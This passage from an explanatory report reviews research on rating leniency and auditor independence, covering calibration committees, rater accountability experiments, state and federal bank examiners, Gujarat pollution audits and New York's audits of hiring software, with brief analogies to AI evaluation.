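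Supervisors may also adjust their draft ratings before the committee meets. *Calibration Committees and Rating Distribution Guidance Effects on Leniency Bias* (Patterson, 2023) tested this in an online experiment. Some participants expected a committee of peers to review their ratings, and some received guidance on how ratings should be distributed. Participants who expected a committee tended to be more lenient, especially towards low performers. Guidance reduced leniency and weakened the effect of expecting a committee.

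One possible reason is bargaining. A supervisor who thinks an employee deserves a 3, and expects the committee to take off a point, can propose a 4 so that the final rating is a 3. The experiment can't show how strong this effect would be in a company, because online participants don't have to work with the people they rate. Real supervisors would have more reason to pad a rating, but doing it every year could damage their reputation.

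Padding would also make committees look more effective than they are. Suppose a supervisor would give an average rating of 3.5 without a committee, but submits 3.8 because a committee will review the ratings, and the committee cuts the average back to 3.5. A researcher who compares drafts with final ratings would conclude that the committee had removed 0.3 points of leniency, though employees got the same ratings as they would have without it. Demeré and colleagues made this comparison at a company where supervisors worked under a committee, so their results could include some of this effect. But supervisors there moved towards the committee's standard over time, whereas increasing padding would have moved them away from it.

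### Consequences for the supervisor

Supervisors have less reason to inflate ratings if the calibration committee penalizes them for it. Grabner and colleagues examined whether committees do this by following 952 supervisors at the professional services firm from 2010 to 2012. The firm suited the question because the people who heard supervisors defend their draft ratings then rated the supervisors themselves.

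The researchers used two signs of deliberate inflation. One was that the committee had lowered a supervisor's draft ratings by more than the average for that year. The other was that the supervisor had submitted drafts only for employees who already had excellent project ratings. Drafts were optional, so a supervisor could submit them for the strongest employees and leave the weaker ones for discussion.

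Supervisors who showed either sign tended to receive lower ratings themselves, after the researchers controlled for the supervisors' own project work, revenue and previous rating. Their ratings were about 0.08 points lower on the five-point scale for unusually large cuts and 0.23 points lower for submitting only the best. The larger figure is less certain because only about 30 observations showed that behaviour.

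The 0.08 penalty is small, but supervisors also had little to gain from inflating ratings. When the average final rating of a supervisor's staff was a full point higher, the supervisor's own rating was only 0.076 points higher. Supervisors typically had three subordinates, so giving one of them an unearned point would add about 0.025 points to the supervisor's own rating. If these correlations reflect cause and effect, inflating stops being worthwhile once the chance of a penalty exceeds roughly one in four. Supervisors may also have other reasons to be generous, such as avoiding a painful conversation, and the penalty would have to outweigh those too.

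Neither sign of inflation directly affected a supervisor's chance of promotion, though a lower annual rating reduced it indirectly. The spread of the supervisor's draft ratings did have a direct effect. Supervisors at the upper quartile for spread were about 28% more likely to be promoted than those at the lower quartile, and the link was stronger for supervisors with more staff. A partner at the firm told the researchers that "it is striking when a supervisor only has good subordinates".

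The firm thus gave supervisors a reason to avoid the crowding that Demeré and colleagues found. But a wide spread of ratings is only useful if the high and low ratings go to the right people. Grabner and colleagues argue that unskilled supervisors can't easily fake a wide spread, because low ratings lead to confrontations they want to avoid. An ambitious supervisor could still put up with the confrontation and give the low rating to the wrong person.

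It is also unclear how much the penalties changed behaviour. Supervisors who had received large cuts were about half as likely to receive them again the following year, which Grabner and colleagues interpret as a sign that the penalties worked. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, because supervisors who are unusually generous one year tend to be less so the next. Grabner and colleagues acknowledge that three years of data was too little to study how supervisors learn.

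### When a panel knows more than one rater

A committee can improve ratings if its members know different things about the employee. Ockenfels, Sliwka and Werner (2024), in *Multi-Rater Performance Evaluations and Incentives*, tested this in a laboratory in Cologne. Participants acting as employees spent four minutes per round counting the 7s in blocks of random digits. Supervisors estimated how many blocks an employee had counted correctly, and were paid more for closer estimates. They saw only the true number plus a random error, typically about three blocks.

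Some supervisors worked alone with one signal. Others worked in groups of three, each with a separate signal, and had 150 seconds to discuss the rating by chat. They earned nothing for a round unless all three gave the same answer. A third set worked alone but saw three signals, which let the researchers separate the effect of more information from the effect of discussion.

In the second half of the experiment, single supervisors with one signal were off by 2.37 blocks on average, and groups were off by 1.75. Single supervisors with three signals were off by 1.52, which was not significantly different from the groups' error. The groups therefore did better than supervisors with one signal because they had more information, and discussion had no measurable further benefit.

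The model behind the experiment also explains why some compression is honest. A rater who wants to be accurate should combine the signal with what is normal for employees in general:

rating = *w* × average signal + (1 − *w*) × expected performance

The weight is *w* = *M*σ² / (*M*σ² + *s*²), where *M* is the number of signals, σ² is the variance of true performance and *s*² is the variance of the error in each signal. In the experiment, *w* should have been 0.53 with one signal and 0.77 with three. If employees normally solve 8.1 blocks and the signals average 12, the best estimate is about 10.2 with one signal and 11.1 with three. A rater with less information is therefore right to stay closer to the average. The supervisors roughly did this, giving a weight of 0.47 to a single signal and 0.65 to three signals shared in a group.

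Better information may also reduce leniency. *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression* (Golman and Bhatia, 2012) models managers who want to be accurate but feel worse about rating someone too low than too high. In the model, this makes them lenient only if they are unsure how good the employee is.

By this reasoning, a committee that pools knowledge should spread ratings out. The committees at the multinational company narrowed them, perhaps because their members generally hadn't seen the employees' work and could contribute little except a comparison. Committees at the professional services firm had more knowledge to pool, because someone other than the supervisor ran about half of an employee's projects and was often at the meeting. An emergency medicine group letter written by one or two leaders has the same weakness as a committee whose members know only what the supervisor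 tells them.

Favouritism played no part in the laboratory experiment, since every supervisor was anonymous and earned the most by being accurate. Company committees do have to deal with it, and the field evidence is mixed. Lillis, Malina and Mundy interviewed managers at four companies for *The Role of Subjectivity in Mitigating Incentive Contracting Risks*. According to a summary by Ockenfels and colleagues, calibration helped to reduce errors and biases at three of the companies but could also introduce new ones. In some companies, ratings have matched other measures of performance better after calibration than before, but this may be partly because committees often had those measures in front of them.

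A committee also needs enough comparable employees under each supervisor to tell whether high ratings come from leniency or from a strong team. Suppose employees are equally likely to deserve each rating from 1 to 5. A supervisor who rates three employees accurately has a 16% chance of giving an average of 4.0 or more. With ten employees, the chance is below 2%. Supervisors at the professional services firm typically had three employees, so a high average in a single year was weak evidence of leniency, and the committee had to rely on what colleagues knew about the individual employees.

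Even a well-informed committee may miss inflation, because it compares supervisors with one another in the same year. If they all become more generous together, none stands out. Its members may also settle on a standard of their own. *'Your comments are meaner than your score'* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) found that reviewers' talk about how to score research grants influenced how much scores varied between panels as well as within them. The studies by Demeré and colleagues and by Grabner and colleagues each followed a company for only three years, which is too short to detect a slow decline in a committee's standard. A committee could check itself by blindly re-rating a few files from earlier years in each session.

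## Whom the rater answers to: appraisal experiments and bank examiners

Calibration committees are one form of rater accountability, which means that raters must justify their ratings or bear consequences when the ratings prove wrong. The evidence on whether committees make raters stricter is mixed. Supervisors at the professional services firm who submitted inflated drafts got lower ratings themselves, which gave them a reason to be strict. But in Patterson's online experiment, people who expected a committee of peers to review their ratings were more generous. The effect of accountability may depend on whom the rater answers to, since the firm's supervisors answered to partners who controlled their careers, while Patterson's participants answered to peers.

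### Facing the person rated

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's research suggests why the audience might matter. According to *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993), a Virginia Tech thesis, Tetlock found that people who must answer to an audience shift their decisions towards its view if they know it, and think harder about the decision if they don't. An employee nearly always wants a high rating, so a rater who has to deliver it in person knows the audience's view in advance. When the audience is a reviewer who only wants the rating to be right, the rater doesn't know which rating the reviewer will favour.

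Klimoski and Inks (1990), in *Accountability forces in performance appraisal*, studied raters who expected to face the person they were rating. Later researchers cite them for the idea that raters prefer whatever decision their audience will accept most readily. A 2002 paper with the same title reports an experiment in which 261 undergraduates rated a fictitious subordinate's clerical work, which was either very good or moderately poor, after learning whether the subordinate thought highly of it. The subordinate's opinion affected the ratings of poor work but not of good work. If managers behave the same way, a weak employee can get a higher rating by claiming to be good but a strong one can't, so their ratings move closer together.

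McNeal (2019), in *The Effects of Rater Performance and Perspective on Rating Leniency*, cites a 2005 study by Yun and colleagues in which raters were more lenient when they knew they would have to give feedback face to face. McNeal also describes a comparison by Bernardin and colleagues in which more agreeable raters tended to be more lenient when they were not accountable. That link disappeared when ratings carried the rater's name and the rater had to discuss them with the employee. Agreeable raters may have become stricter, or the prospect of an awkward meeting may have made the other raters just as lenient.

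In *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance*, Mero and Motowidlo (1995) studied raters who had to justify their ratings to others. Their 247 undergraduates worked through an in-basket exercise, a simulated pile of a manager's paperwork, and watched a videotaped simulation in two sessions over two weeks. Every rater saw the same behaviour on the videotape, so differences in the ratings can't come from differences in the work. In *Where all the Children are Above Average*, Jawahar and Williams (1998) took this experiment and the one by Klimoski and Inks as signs that accountability may reduce leniency, but added that there was little research on how to achieve this with real managers and subordinates.

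That interpretation fits a neutral reviewer better than the employee. The evidence for it also comes from students, who were not deciding anyone's pay and had no colleague to disappoint.

### What the rating is for

Jawahar and Williams's own work shows how much those missing consequences matter. They combined 22 experiments, with a total sample of 57,775, in which some raters believed their ratings would affect pay, promotion or similar decisions, while others believed the ratings were for research, feedback or staff development.

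Ratings with consequences averaged 0.25 standard deviations higher than research ratings. Jawahar and Williams then corrected for the unreliability of performance ratings, which makes real differences look smaller relative to the spread of scores. They assumed a reliability of 0.60 and divided by its square root, which gives 0.32. With a gap of that size, an employee who would get an average rating for research gets one higher than about 63% of research ratings when pay depends on it.

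The effect was much larger in some settings than in others.

| Where the effect was larger | Gap (standard deviations) | Where it was smaller | Gap (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field studies | 0.41 | Laboratory studies | 0.09 |
| Raters from organisations | 0.50 | Student raters | 0.22 |
| Superiors rating subordinates | 0.40 | Subordinates rating superiors | 0.09 |

The laboratory studies were also the least likely to use real managers, so these comparisons overlap and don't confirm one another as strongly as the table suggests. But they all imply that laboratory experiments with students understate leniency at work.

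The studies behind the average also disagree a lot. Roughly half of the earlier ones had found no such effect. Three studies supplied 92% of the sample of 57,775, and one of them, on naval appraisals, supplied 34,504. Jawahar and Williams therefore gave every study equal weight, which lowered the uncorrected estimate from 0.40 to 0.25 but made it much less sensitive to the naval study. They estimated that the true effect could range from −0.46 to 1.11 across settings. If effects follow a bell curve, that range implies that consequences make raters stricter in about one setting in five.

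Some raters may become more careful when they think their ratings matter. McNeal cites a study by Tziner and colleagues in which raters who believed their ratings would affect important decisions were less lenient than those who thought the appraisal didn't matter. But the less lenient raters might have worked for better-run organisations, and the finding concerns what raters believed rather than what the researchers told them.

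A gap of a third of a standard deviation would do little harm if every rater added the same amount. Researchers can test whether consequences also make ratings less informative by checking how well research and administrative ratings agree with other evidence about the same people. The results Jawahar and Williams cite are mixed. Job interview scores had a correlation of 0.47 with research ratings and 0.36 with administrative ones. For two tests of mental ability, the correlation was higher with administrative ratings, at 0.83 against 0.57, but the 0.83 came from only 581 people. Personality tests correlated almost equally with both.

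### Paying raters to be right

An online experiment gives a clearer answer because the researchers knew exactly how well each person had worked. In *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Kusterer and Sliwka, 2023), 780 workers typed text from hard-to-read images, ten on each of ten pages. Other participants acted as supervisors. Each saw one worker's results on either one or four randomly chosen pages and estimated the percentage correct across all ten.

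In some versions, the worker earned a bonus of up to $2 that rose with the rating. In some versions, the supervisor lost money for inaccuracy, and the loss grew with the square of the error. A 20-point error cost the supervisor 16 cents out of $4.

| Pages seen | Worker's pay depends on rating | Supervisor paid for accuracy | Average performance | Average rating | Variation in performance that ratings predict |
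|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | No | No | 42.6 | 43.2 | 18.0% |
| One | Yes | No | 42.8 | 51.5 | 7.5% |
| One | Yes | Yes | 42.4 | 46.7 | 13.4% |
| One | No | Yes | 42.4 | 42.6 | 12.0% |
| Four | Yes | No | 42.7 | 50.4 | 16.8% |
| Four | Yes | Yes | 42.3 | 45.6 | 26.4% |

Supervisors were hardly lenient when nothing depended on their ratings. When the worker's pay depended on the rating, the average rating rose by 8.3 points, which gave the worker, a stranger, about 17 cents more at no cost to the supervisor. These ratings also predicted less than half as much of the variation in performance as those given with nothing at stake.

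Kusterer and Sliwka's model explains why the two effects go together. In slightly simplified form, a supervisor gives

rating = best estimate of performance + *c* × *s* / *a*

where *c* is how much the supervisor cares about the worker's welfare, *s* is how much the worker gains from each extra point, and *a* is how much the supervisor cares about accuracy. Readers can't simply subtract the second term, because *c* differs from one supervisor to the next.

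Suppose three supervisors would add 0, 8 and 16 points. Doubling *a* reduces these to 0, 4 and 8, halving both the average leniency and the spread between supervisors. The lower average brings the ratings closer to the truth at face value, and the smaller spread makes them more useful even to someone who already corrects for average leniency. In the experiment, paying for accuracy removed about two-thirds of the leniency that the worker's bonus had caused, and the share of variation that ratings predicted rose from 7.5% to 13.4%.

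When the worker's pay didn't depend on the rating, raters showed almost no leniency, so paying them for accuracy made no significant difference.

Raters who saw four pages instead of one gave nearly the same average rating, but their ratings predicted roughly twice as much of the variation in performance. Golman and Bhatia's model implied that better information would also reduce leniency, but Kusterer and Sliwka found no significant reduction.

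The researchers also measured how willing each supervisor was to share money with a randomly chosen worker. Unexpectedly, more generous supervisors took longer over the rating and were more accurate on average, and the worker's bonus didn't make them noticeably more lenient than the others. Everyone was anonymous, however, so supervisors couldn't favor their friends. Kusterer and Sliwka suggest that the best evaluator may be someone who cares about others but is socially distant from the people being rated.

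### Supervisors who know their staff

In a real workplace, supervisors do have particular people to help. Breuer, Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Social Ties and Subjective Performance Evaluations*, looked for the effect in a call centre that kept several measures of performance more objective than supervisors' ratings. Among employees with the same measured performance, they found strong evidence that those in smaller teams received higher ratings, and some evidence that supervisors gave higher ratings to employees they had rated before.

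Breuer and colleagues interpret both results as signs that closer social ties make supervisors more lenient. A supervisor of six people probably knows each of them better than a supervisor of thirty does, and has more to lose from a quarrel. But the supervisor of a smaller team may also see work the measures miss, such as calming angry callers or training new colleagues. The second result is also hard to interpret because the employees a supervisor has rated before are those who stayed, and they may be better in ways the company didn't measure. The Marine Corps data on officers' first reports from a new superior were ambiguous for a similar reason.

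If people who know a candidate well also tend to favour that candidate, giving them a reason to use their knowledge honestly would help.

### Paying for a good referral in Kolkata

Beaman and Magruder (2012) tried this with job referrals in *Who Gets the Job Referral*. A referral is the simplest form of recommendation, because the referrer vouches for one candidate by choosing them over everyone else. Employers often rely on referrals, and 45% of the employees in Beaman and Magruder's sample had helped a friend or relative get a job at their own workplace.

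In the first half of 2009, Beaman and Magruder invited men from randomly selected households on the outskirts of Kolkata to a temporary workplace, where 561 of them did logic puzzles with coloured squares. Each earned 135 rupees, more than a typical day's income in the area. The researchers then offered each man money to come back with a male friend or relative who would be good at the same task. They assigned the terms of the offer at random.

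| Offer | Guaranteed fee (rupees) | Bonus for the referral's performance (rupees) | Number of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low fixed fee | 60 | None | 71 |
| Low fixed fee | 80 | None | 117 |
| High fixed fee | 110 | None | 122 |
| Small bonus | 60 | 0 to 20 | 116 |
| Large bonus | 60 | 0 to 50 | 136 |

The bonus might have changed how hard the men coached their friends as well as whom they chose. To isolate the effect on whom they chose, Beaman and Magruder told every man on a bonus contract, before his friend began the puzzles, that he would get the full bonus however the friend performed.

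Men whose pay depended on the referral's performance were 7 percentage points less likely to bring a relative than men paid a fixed fee, and 8 points more likely to bring a coworker. The drop in relatives is large, given that fewer than 15% of the men brought one at all. A relative may be the person a man most wants to help, and many families in such neighbourhoods rely on each other when money is short, so men on a fixed fee had good reason to do a relative a favour at the employer's expense.

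Only men who were good at the puzzles themselves made better referrals, and they did so only when their own pay depended on it. Men who were bad at the puzzles showed little ability to find good candidates however they were paid, and they couldn't predict how their referrals would do. Beaman and Magruder couldn't rule out that these men also knew fewer people who were good at puzzles.

An employer could not easily have picked out the same people from their CVs. Young, well-educated referrals did best overall, but age, education and similar characteristics didn't explain why the skilled men's referrals performed so well under the bonus contracts. The skilled men knew something useful about their acquaintances, and the bonus gave them a reason to use it.

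The experiment covered a single day's work. A man who recommends a friend for a permanent job faces more pressure from the friend, but he also has a reputation with the employer to protect. Beaman and Magruder expect the trade-off to be similar because both incentives grow. Consequences for being wrong improve a recommendation only if the recommender can tell good candidates from bad ones, and this result probably applies more widely than the one about the trade-off.

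### Two supervisors for the same bank

Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who are professionals with legal powers and, unlike auditors, are not hired by the bank. Examiners still differ in how strict they are. Each US state supervises the banks it charters, but state and federal supervisors take turns examining the same bank on a schedule fixed by law, and both apply the same rules.

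Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to measure the difference in leniency between state and federal supervisors. The bank can't choose which supervisor comes next, and neither supervisor can wait for a good year. The study compares ratings of the same bank, so lasting differences between banks can't explain a difference in ratings. Comparing banks under state supervision with banks under federal supervision would not have worked, because weaker banks might seek out the more lenient supervisor.

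Examiners rate banks from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. If a bank's condition never changes but federal examiners are stricter, its ratings might run 2, 3, 2, 3 as the supervisors take turns. If the bank instead deteriorates, its rating goes from 2 to 3 and stays there until the bank recovers. Real changes are about equally likely to fall in either supervisor's turn, so they cancel out across many banks, and any remaining alternation comes from the examiners.

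The published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* reports that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and that state supervisors partly reversed this by upgrading more often. Banks also reported worse assets, lower returns and more capital relative to their risks under federal supervisors. A bank's loans are unlikely to go bad whenever a federal examiner takes over, so federal examiners were probably making banks recognise losses that state examiners had let pass.

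The frequency of downgrades doesn't show whether state regulators were too lenient or federal ones too harsh, but later events suggest that the states were too lenient. Agarwal and colleagues found that where state regulators were more lenient than federal ones, more banks failed and banks repaid less of the government assistance they had received. In the 2013 version of their paper, they also report that a state regulator's relative leniency towards a bank predicted severe distress at that bank later.

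Part of that link may come from the local economy. A state in recession will have more failing banks whoever examines them, and its examiners may go easy on banks to keep credit flowing. This is plausible because Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the gap arose mainly from how much weight each regulator gave to local economic conditions, and partly from differences in staff and money. The rotation is therefore stronger evidence that the two supervisors had different standards than that the lenient standard caused banks to fail.

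The explanation of the gap also changed between versions. In 2012, Agarwal and colleagues attributed some of the differences to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over its regulator. In later versions, they found no support for explanations based on state regulators' self-interest, including the "revolving door" through which examiners take jobs at banks they supervised. But the rotation can reveal the effect of a motive only if that motive affects one group more than the other. If hopes of a bank job made state and federal examiners equally lenient, their ratings would still agree.

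Two of the four authors worked at Federal Reserve Banks when the association of state bank supervisors (CSBS 2012) sent them its comments on the first version. The Federal Reserve is one of the federal supervisors in the comparison, so the authors had some interest in the result. That interest is less likely to affect a comparison based on the fixed rotation than one based on hand-picked banks.

State examiners answer to a state whose economy depends on its banks, and this seems to have raised their average rating. Moving supervisors further away is not a simple fix, because being close to a bank can help an examiner see what it is doing. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, studied what happened when a US bank regulator closed some of its field offices. The banks those offices had supervised paid out cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar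 banks in the same place at the same time, which raised their risk of failure. Only the regulator's distance from the banks had changed, so the loss of nearby examiners appears to have weakened supervision.

Rotating between a local and a distant supervisor gives some of the advantages of each, but it doesn't make either more accurate. The state and federal supervisors in the study kept disagreeing even though each knew the other would examine the same bank. Rotation also wouldn't reveal inflation if both supervisors relaxed their standards together.

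### Accuracy needs an outcome to check against

Tying raters' pay to the truth produced the clearest improvements in accuracy, both in Kusterer and Sliwka's experiment and in Kolkata. Ratings were mostly higher on average when raters had to face the person they rated or knew that a rating would affect someone's pay. In Kusterer and Sliwka's experiment, the effect on pay also made ratings less informative. Requiring raters to justify their ratings to a neutral reviewer is promising, but the evidence comes largely from studies of students, and the Army's ratings inflated even though it required raters to justify extreme scores.

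The researchers in both successful experiments could check the rater quickly. Kusterer and Sliwka already had each worker's true score, and Beaman and Magruder could time the referred workers as they solved the puzzles. A bank may take years to fail, by which time its examiner may have retired, and a rare failure is weak evidence of whether one rating was right. Paying examiners by results would therefore reward luck as well as judgement. A second examiner's rating of the same bank comes much sooner, but it can only show whether the two examiners disagree.

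## Auditors paid by the audited: pollution in Gujarat and hiring software in New York

Unlike US banks, which can't choose whether a state or a federal examiner comes next, most companies that need an audit choose and pay their auditor. An auditor may therefore soften a report to keep a client. Letting clients choose can also push ratings up even if every auditor reports exactly what they find.

### The best of three honest ratings

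The economists Skreta and Veldkamp studied this problem in 2009 for credit ratings, the grades that agencies give to bonds and similar assets. The companies that sell these assets had been paying for their own ratings since the 1970s, but an upward bias had appeared only recently, so this conflict of interest alone couldn't explain it. Skreta and Veldkamp proposed that the growing complexity of the assets triggered the bias.

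In their model, each agency's rating is right on average, but an issuer can shop around for a good one. Suppose an asset deserves 70 points out of 100, and each of three agencies is equally likely to rate it 5 points too low, exactly right or 5 points too high. An issuer who orders one rating and publishes it gets 70 on average. An issuer who orders all three and publishes the highest gets a 75 in 19 cases out of 27, and 73.3 on average.

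A more complex asset is harder to rate, so honest agencies disagree more. If their errors are 15 points instead of 5, the best of three ratings averages 80. The best of five would average 83, so more competition between honest raters makes the bias worse.

Complexity also affects whether shopping for ratings is worth the cost. Suppose each extra point adds $1,000 to the asset's price and two more ratings cost $5,000. Shopping would raise the simple asset's price by about $3,300, which doesn't cover the fees, so its issuer won't shop. It would raise the complex asset's price by $10,000, so that issuer will. As complex assets replace simple ones, published ratings go from accurate to 10 points too high, although no agency has lowered its standard. Investors could subtract the 10 points if they knew how many ratings each issuer had ordered, but they may see only the published one. AI systems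 are probably complex in this sense, since honest assessors who use different harnesses can get different results from the same model.

Clients can also favour lenient auditors without seeing two reports on the same product. Suppose half of all clients use strict auditors, who pass 60% of their clients, and half use lenient auditors, who pass 90%. Clients who pass keep their auditor, and clients who fail switch to the other kind the next year. If a client's chance of passing depends only on the kind of auditor, the overall pass rate inflates from 75% to about 80% in the second year and eventually settles at 84%, even though no auditor has become less strict. By then the lenient auditors have four-fifths of the clients.

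### False readings in Gujarat

Auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat were not so honest. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits the factory in three seasons, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution control board. The factory chooses and pays the audit firm.

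The rules already required audit teams to have technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the board strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all said the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At the prices plants paid, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

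The researchers sent staff from independent engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places, without warning. The legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney gases, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of plants met the limit and that 73% were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The college staff found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

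The engineers' readings would also have clustered below the limit if the clustering had an innocent cause. For example, plants might have spent just enough on filters to comply, or the regulator might have set a limit that most plants could barely meet.

The engineers also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to report by default that a plant narrowly complied than to measure and document a very clean chimney. Clean and dirty plants therefore ended up with similar figures. Much of this compression came from auditors making up numbers rather than from generosity.

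### Four changes at once

The researchers then worked with the pollution board to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 of them to the new system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

Plants in the new system had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. The auditor got a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, so the plant had no control over it. Engineers re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks, and the auditors knew this could happen. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

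Near the end of the second year, engineers re-checked readings at plants in both groups. The figures below for all pollutants are approximate because they combine several of the study's estimates.

| Share of readings | Auditors hired by plants | Engineers at the same plants | Assigned auditors | Engineers at the same plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particulates, just below the limit | 73.0% | 18.9% | 39.1% | 14.5% |
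| All pollutants, just below the limit | 36.7% | 9.7% | 17.9% | 9.4% |
| All pollutants, within the limit | 84.5% | 55.7% | 66.9% | 61.5% |

Auditors hired by the plants overstated compliance by about 29 percentage points. Assigned auditors overstated it by about 5, a reduction of roughly 80%. Their favourable readings were also much more trustworthy. When a plant's own auditor reported a reading within the limit, the chance that this was true was at most 66% (55.7/84.5), compared with at most 92% for an assigned auditor.

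In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When the researchers compared each firm with itself, the firms still reported higher pollution at plants that hadn't chosen them, so the difference didn't arise only because more honest firms volunteered for the new system. The same auditors did less false reporting when the plant stopped paying them and someone might check their work.

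About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants in the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the trial, the board had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

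Assigned auditors found far more violations than the auditors the other plants had hired, so a reader who saw only the audit reports, and not the engineers' measurements, would have wrongly concluded that the new system made plants dirtier.

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. They argue, plausibly, that the changes depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring an auditor business, even with re-checks. If the researchers had assigned auditors but left the fee at the market price, the fee would not have covered the cost of measuring pollution. A higher fee without re-checks would have left auditors free to keep the money and take a bribe as well.

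Pay for accuracy is a partial exception, because it started a year after the other changes. Duflo and colleagues found evidence that it improved reporting further, but this evidence is weaker than the rest because all the assigned auditors started receiving the incentive at the same time. The higher fee probably did little by itself. The researchers estimated that honest measurement cost an auditor an extra 26,000 rupees per plant, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than the old one.

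The trial shows that Gujarat's auditors were lenient in 2009 and 2010, but it doesn't show whether they had become more lenient since 1996. They may have filed false readings from the start.

### Auditors who return to the same factory

Gujarat's limit of three consecutive years addresses a different worry, that auditors become less strict with people they know. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2021) summarises a study of nearly 17,000 audits that checked whether nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world followed codes of conduct. Auditors reported fewer violations when the audit team had visited the supplier before, and when the supplier rather than the buyer paid for the audit.

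Both findings fit the idea that closer ties make auditors lenient, but neither comes from an experiment. A second audit may find fewer problems because the factory fixed some after the first. The fairest comparison is between second audits by returning auditors and those by new ones, because a real improvement would show up in both. The suppliers who pay for their own audits may also be the ones with fewer problems. The Gujarat study makes the result on payment more convincing, because researchers there randomly chose which plants would stop paying their auditors.

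Requiring clients to change auditors regularly doesn't stop them from choosing lenient ones. Plants in Gujarat had to replace their auditors after three years, but they could pick others with a reputation for leniency, which may be why false readings were common despite the rule.

Changing auditors often could also make audits worse if the new auditors know less. *Monitoring the Monitors* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2014), an earlier account of the factory study, found that experienced and highly trained auditors were the strictest. A company that wants strict audits should therefore replace a returning auditor with someone equally experienced, but such people may be hard to find in a field as small as AI assessment.

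### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City tried to make companies publish audits of their AI tools several years before Illinois did. Its Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, applies to software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers who use such software must hire an independent auditor every year to check it for bias by race and sex, post a summary of the results on their website, and tell job applicants that they use the software.

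The audit reports an "impact ratio" for each group, the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

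This leaves auditors less room for generosity than a written verdict would, but they still have to make some choices. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules don't specify how auditors should access the software, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An audit can also leave out data from particular periods, as long as it discloses the omission.

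In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the audits in autumn 2023, as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After the researchers had checked the results and contacted the employers, the total was 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Even among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, only 14 had posted an audit.

No one can tell from these counts how many employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The law covers software only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a manager's. Two employers can use the same software and only one will need an audit, depending on how they describe their hiring process. Of the 26 employers who answered the researchers' questions, 23 said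 the law didn't apply to them. Illinois gives AI developers less room to argue that they are exempt, because its audit requirement depends on revenue.

Outsiders can't tell why an employer has posted nothing, a problem the study's title refers to. The employer may not use such software, may consider itself exempt, may still be looking for an auditor or may have hidden a bad result. The students may also have missed a report that was on the website.

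### Honest audits that only some employers post

The audits that the students found looked very good, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. This could be because auditors were lenient or because employers posted only good audits.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. In interviews for a companion study, people who audit hiring software said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several audit providers said clients had paid for audits of software covered by the law and then declined to post them. *Null Compliance* also mentions an employer that had taken down its audit before the students began their search. An archived copy shows impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer didn't reply to the researchers, and it may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the software in New York.

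Employers have a financial reason to withhold bad results. The city's fines go up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or about $547,500 a year. Publishing a low impact ratio could cost an employer far more, because it gives evidence to federal regulators and to any rejected applicant who wants to sue.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose 1,000 of a city's 4,000 employers use hiring software, and half of those use software with an impact ratio below 0.8. Half of the employers in each group decide that the law doesn't apply to them. The other 500 hire auditors who measure every ratio perfectly. Employers post 90% of the audits that find a ratio of at least 0.8 and 10% of those that find a lower one.

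Of the 250 audits the public sees, 225 (90%) are good, although half of the software in use is below the threshold. The public can't learn much from an employer's failure to post an audit either, because only 475 of the 3,750 employers who post nothing, or about 13%, have software below the threshold. The rest have good software or none at all. If employers were more likely to call themselves exempt when they expected a bad result, the published audits would look even better.

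A larger collection suggests the filter is far from complete. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Of the 116 audits, contained in 44 reports, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

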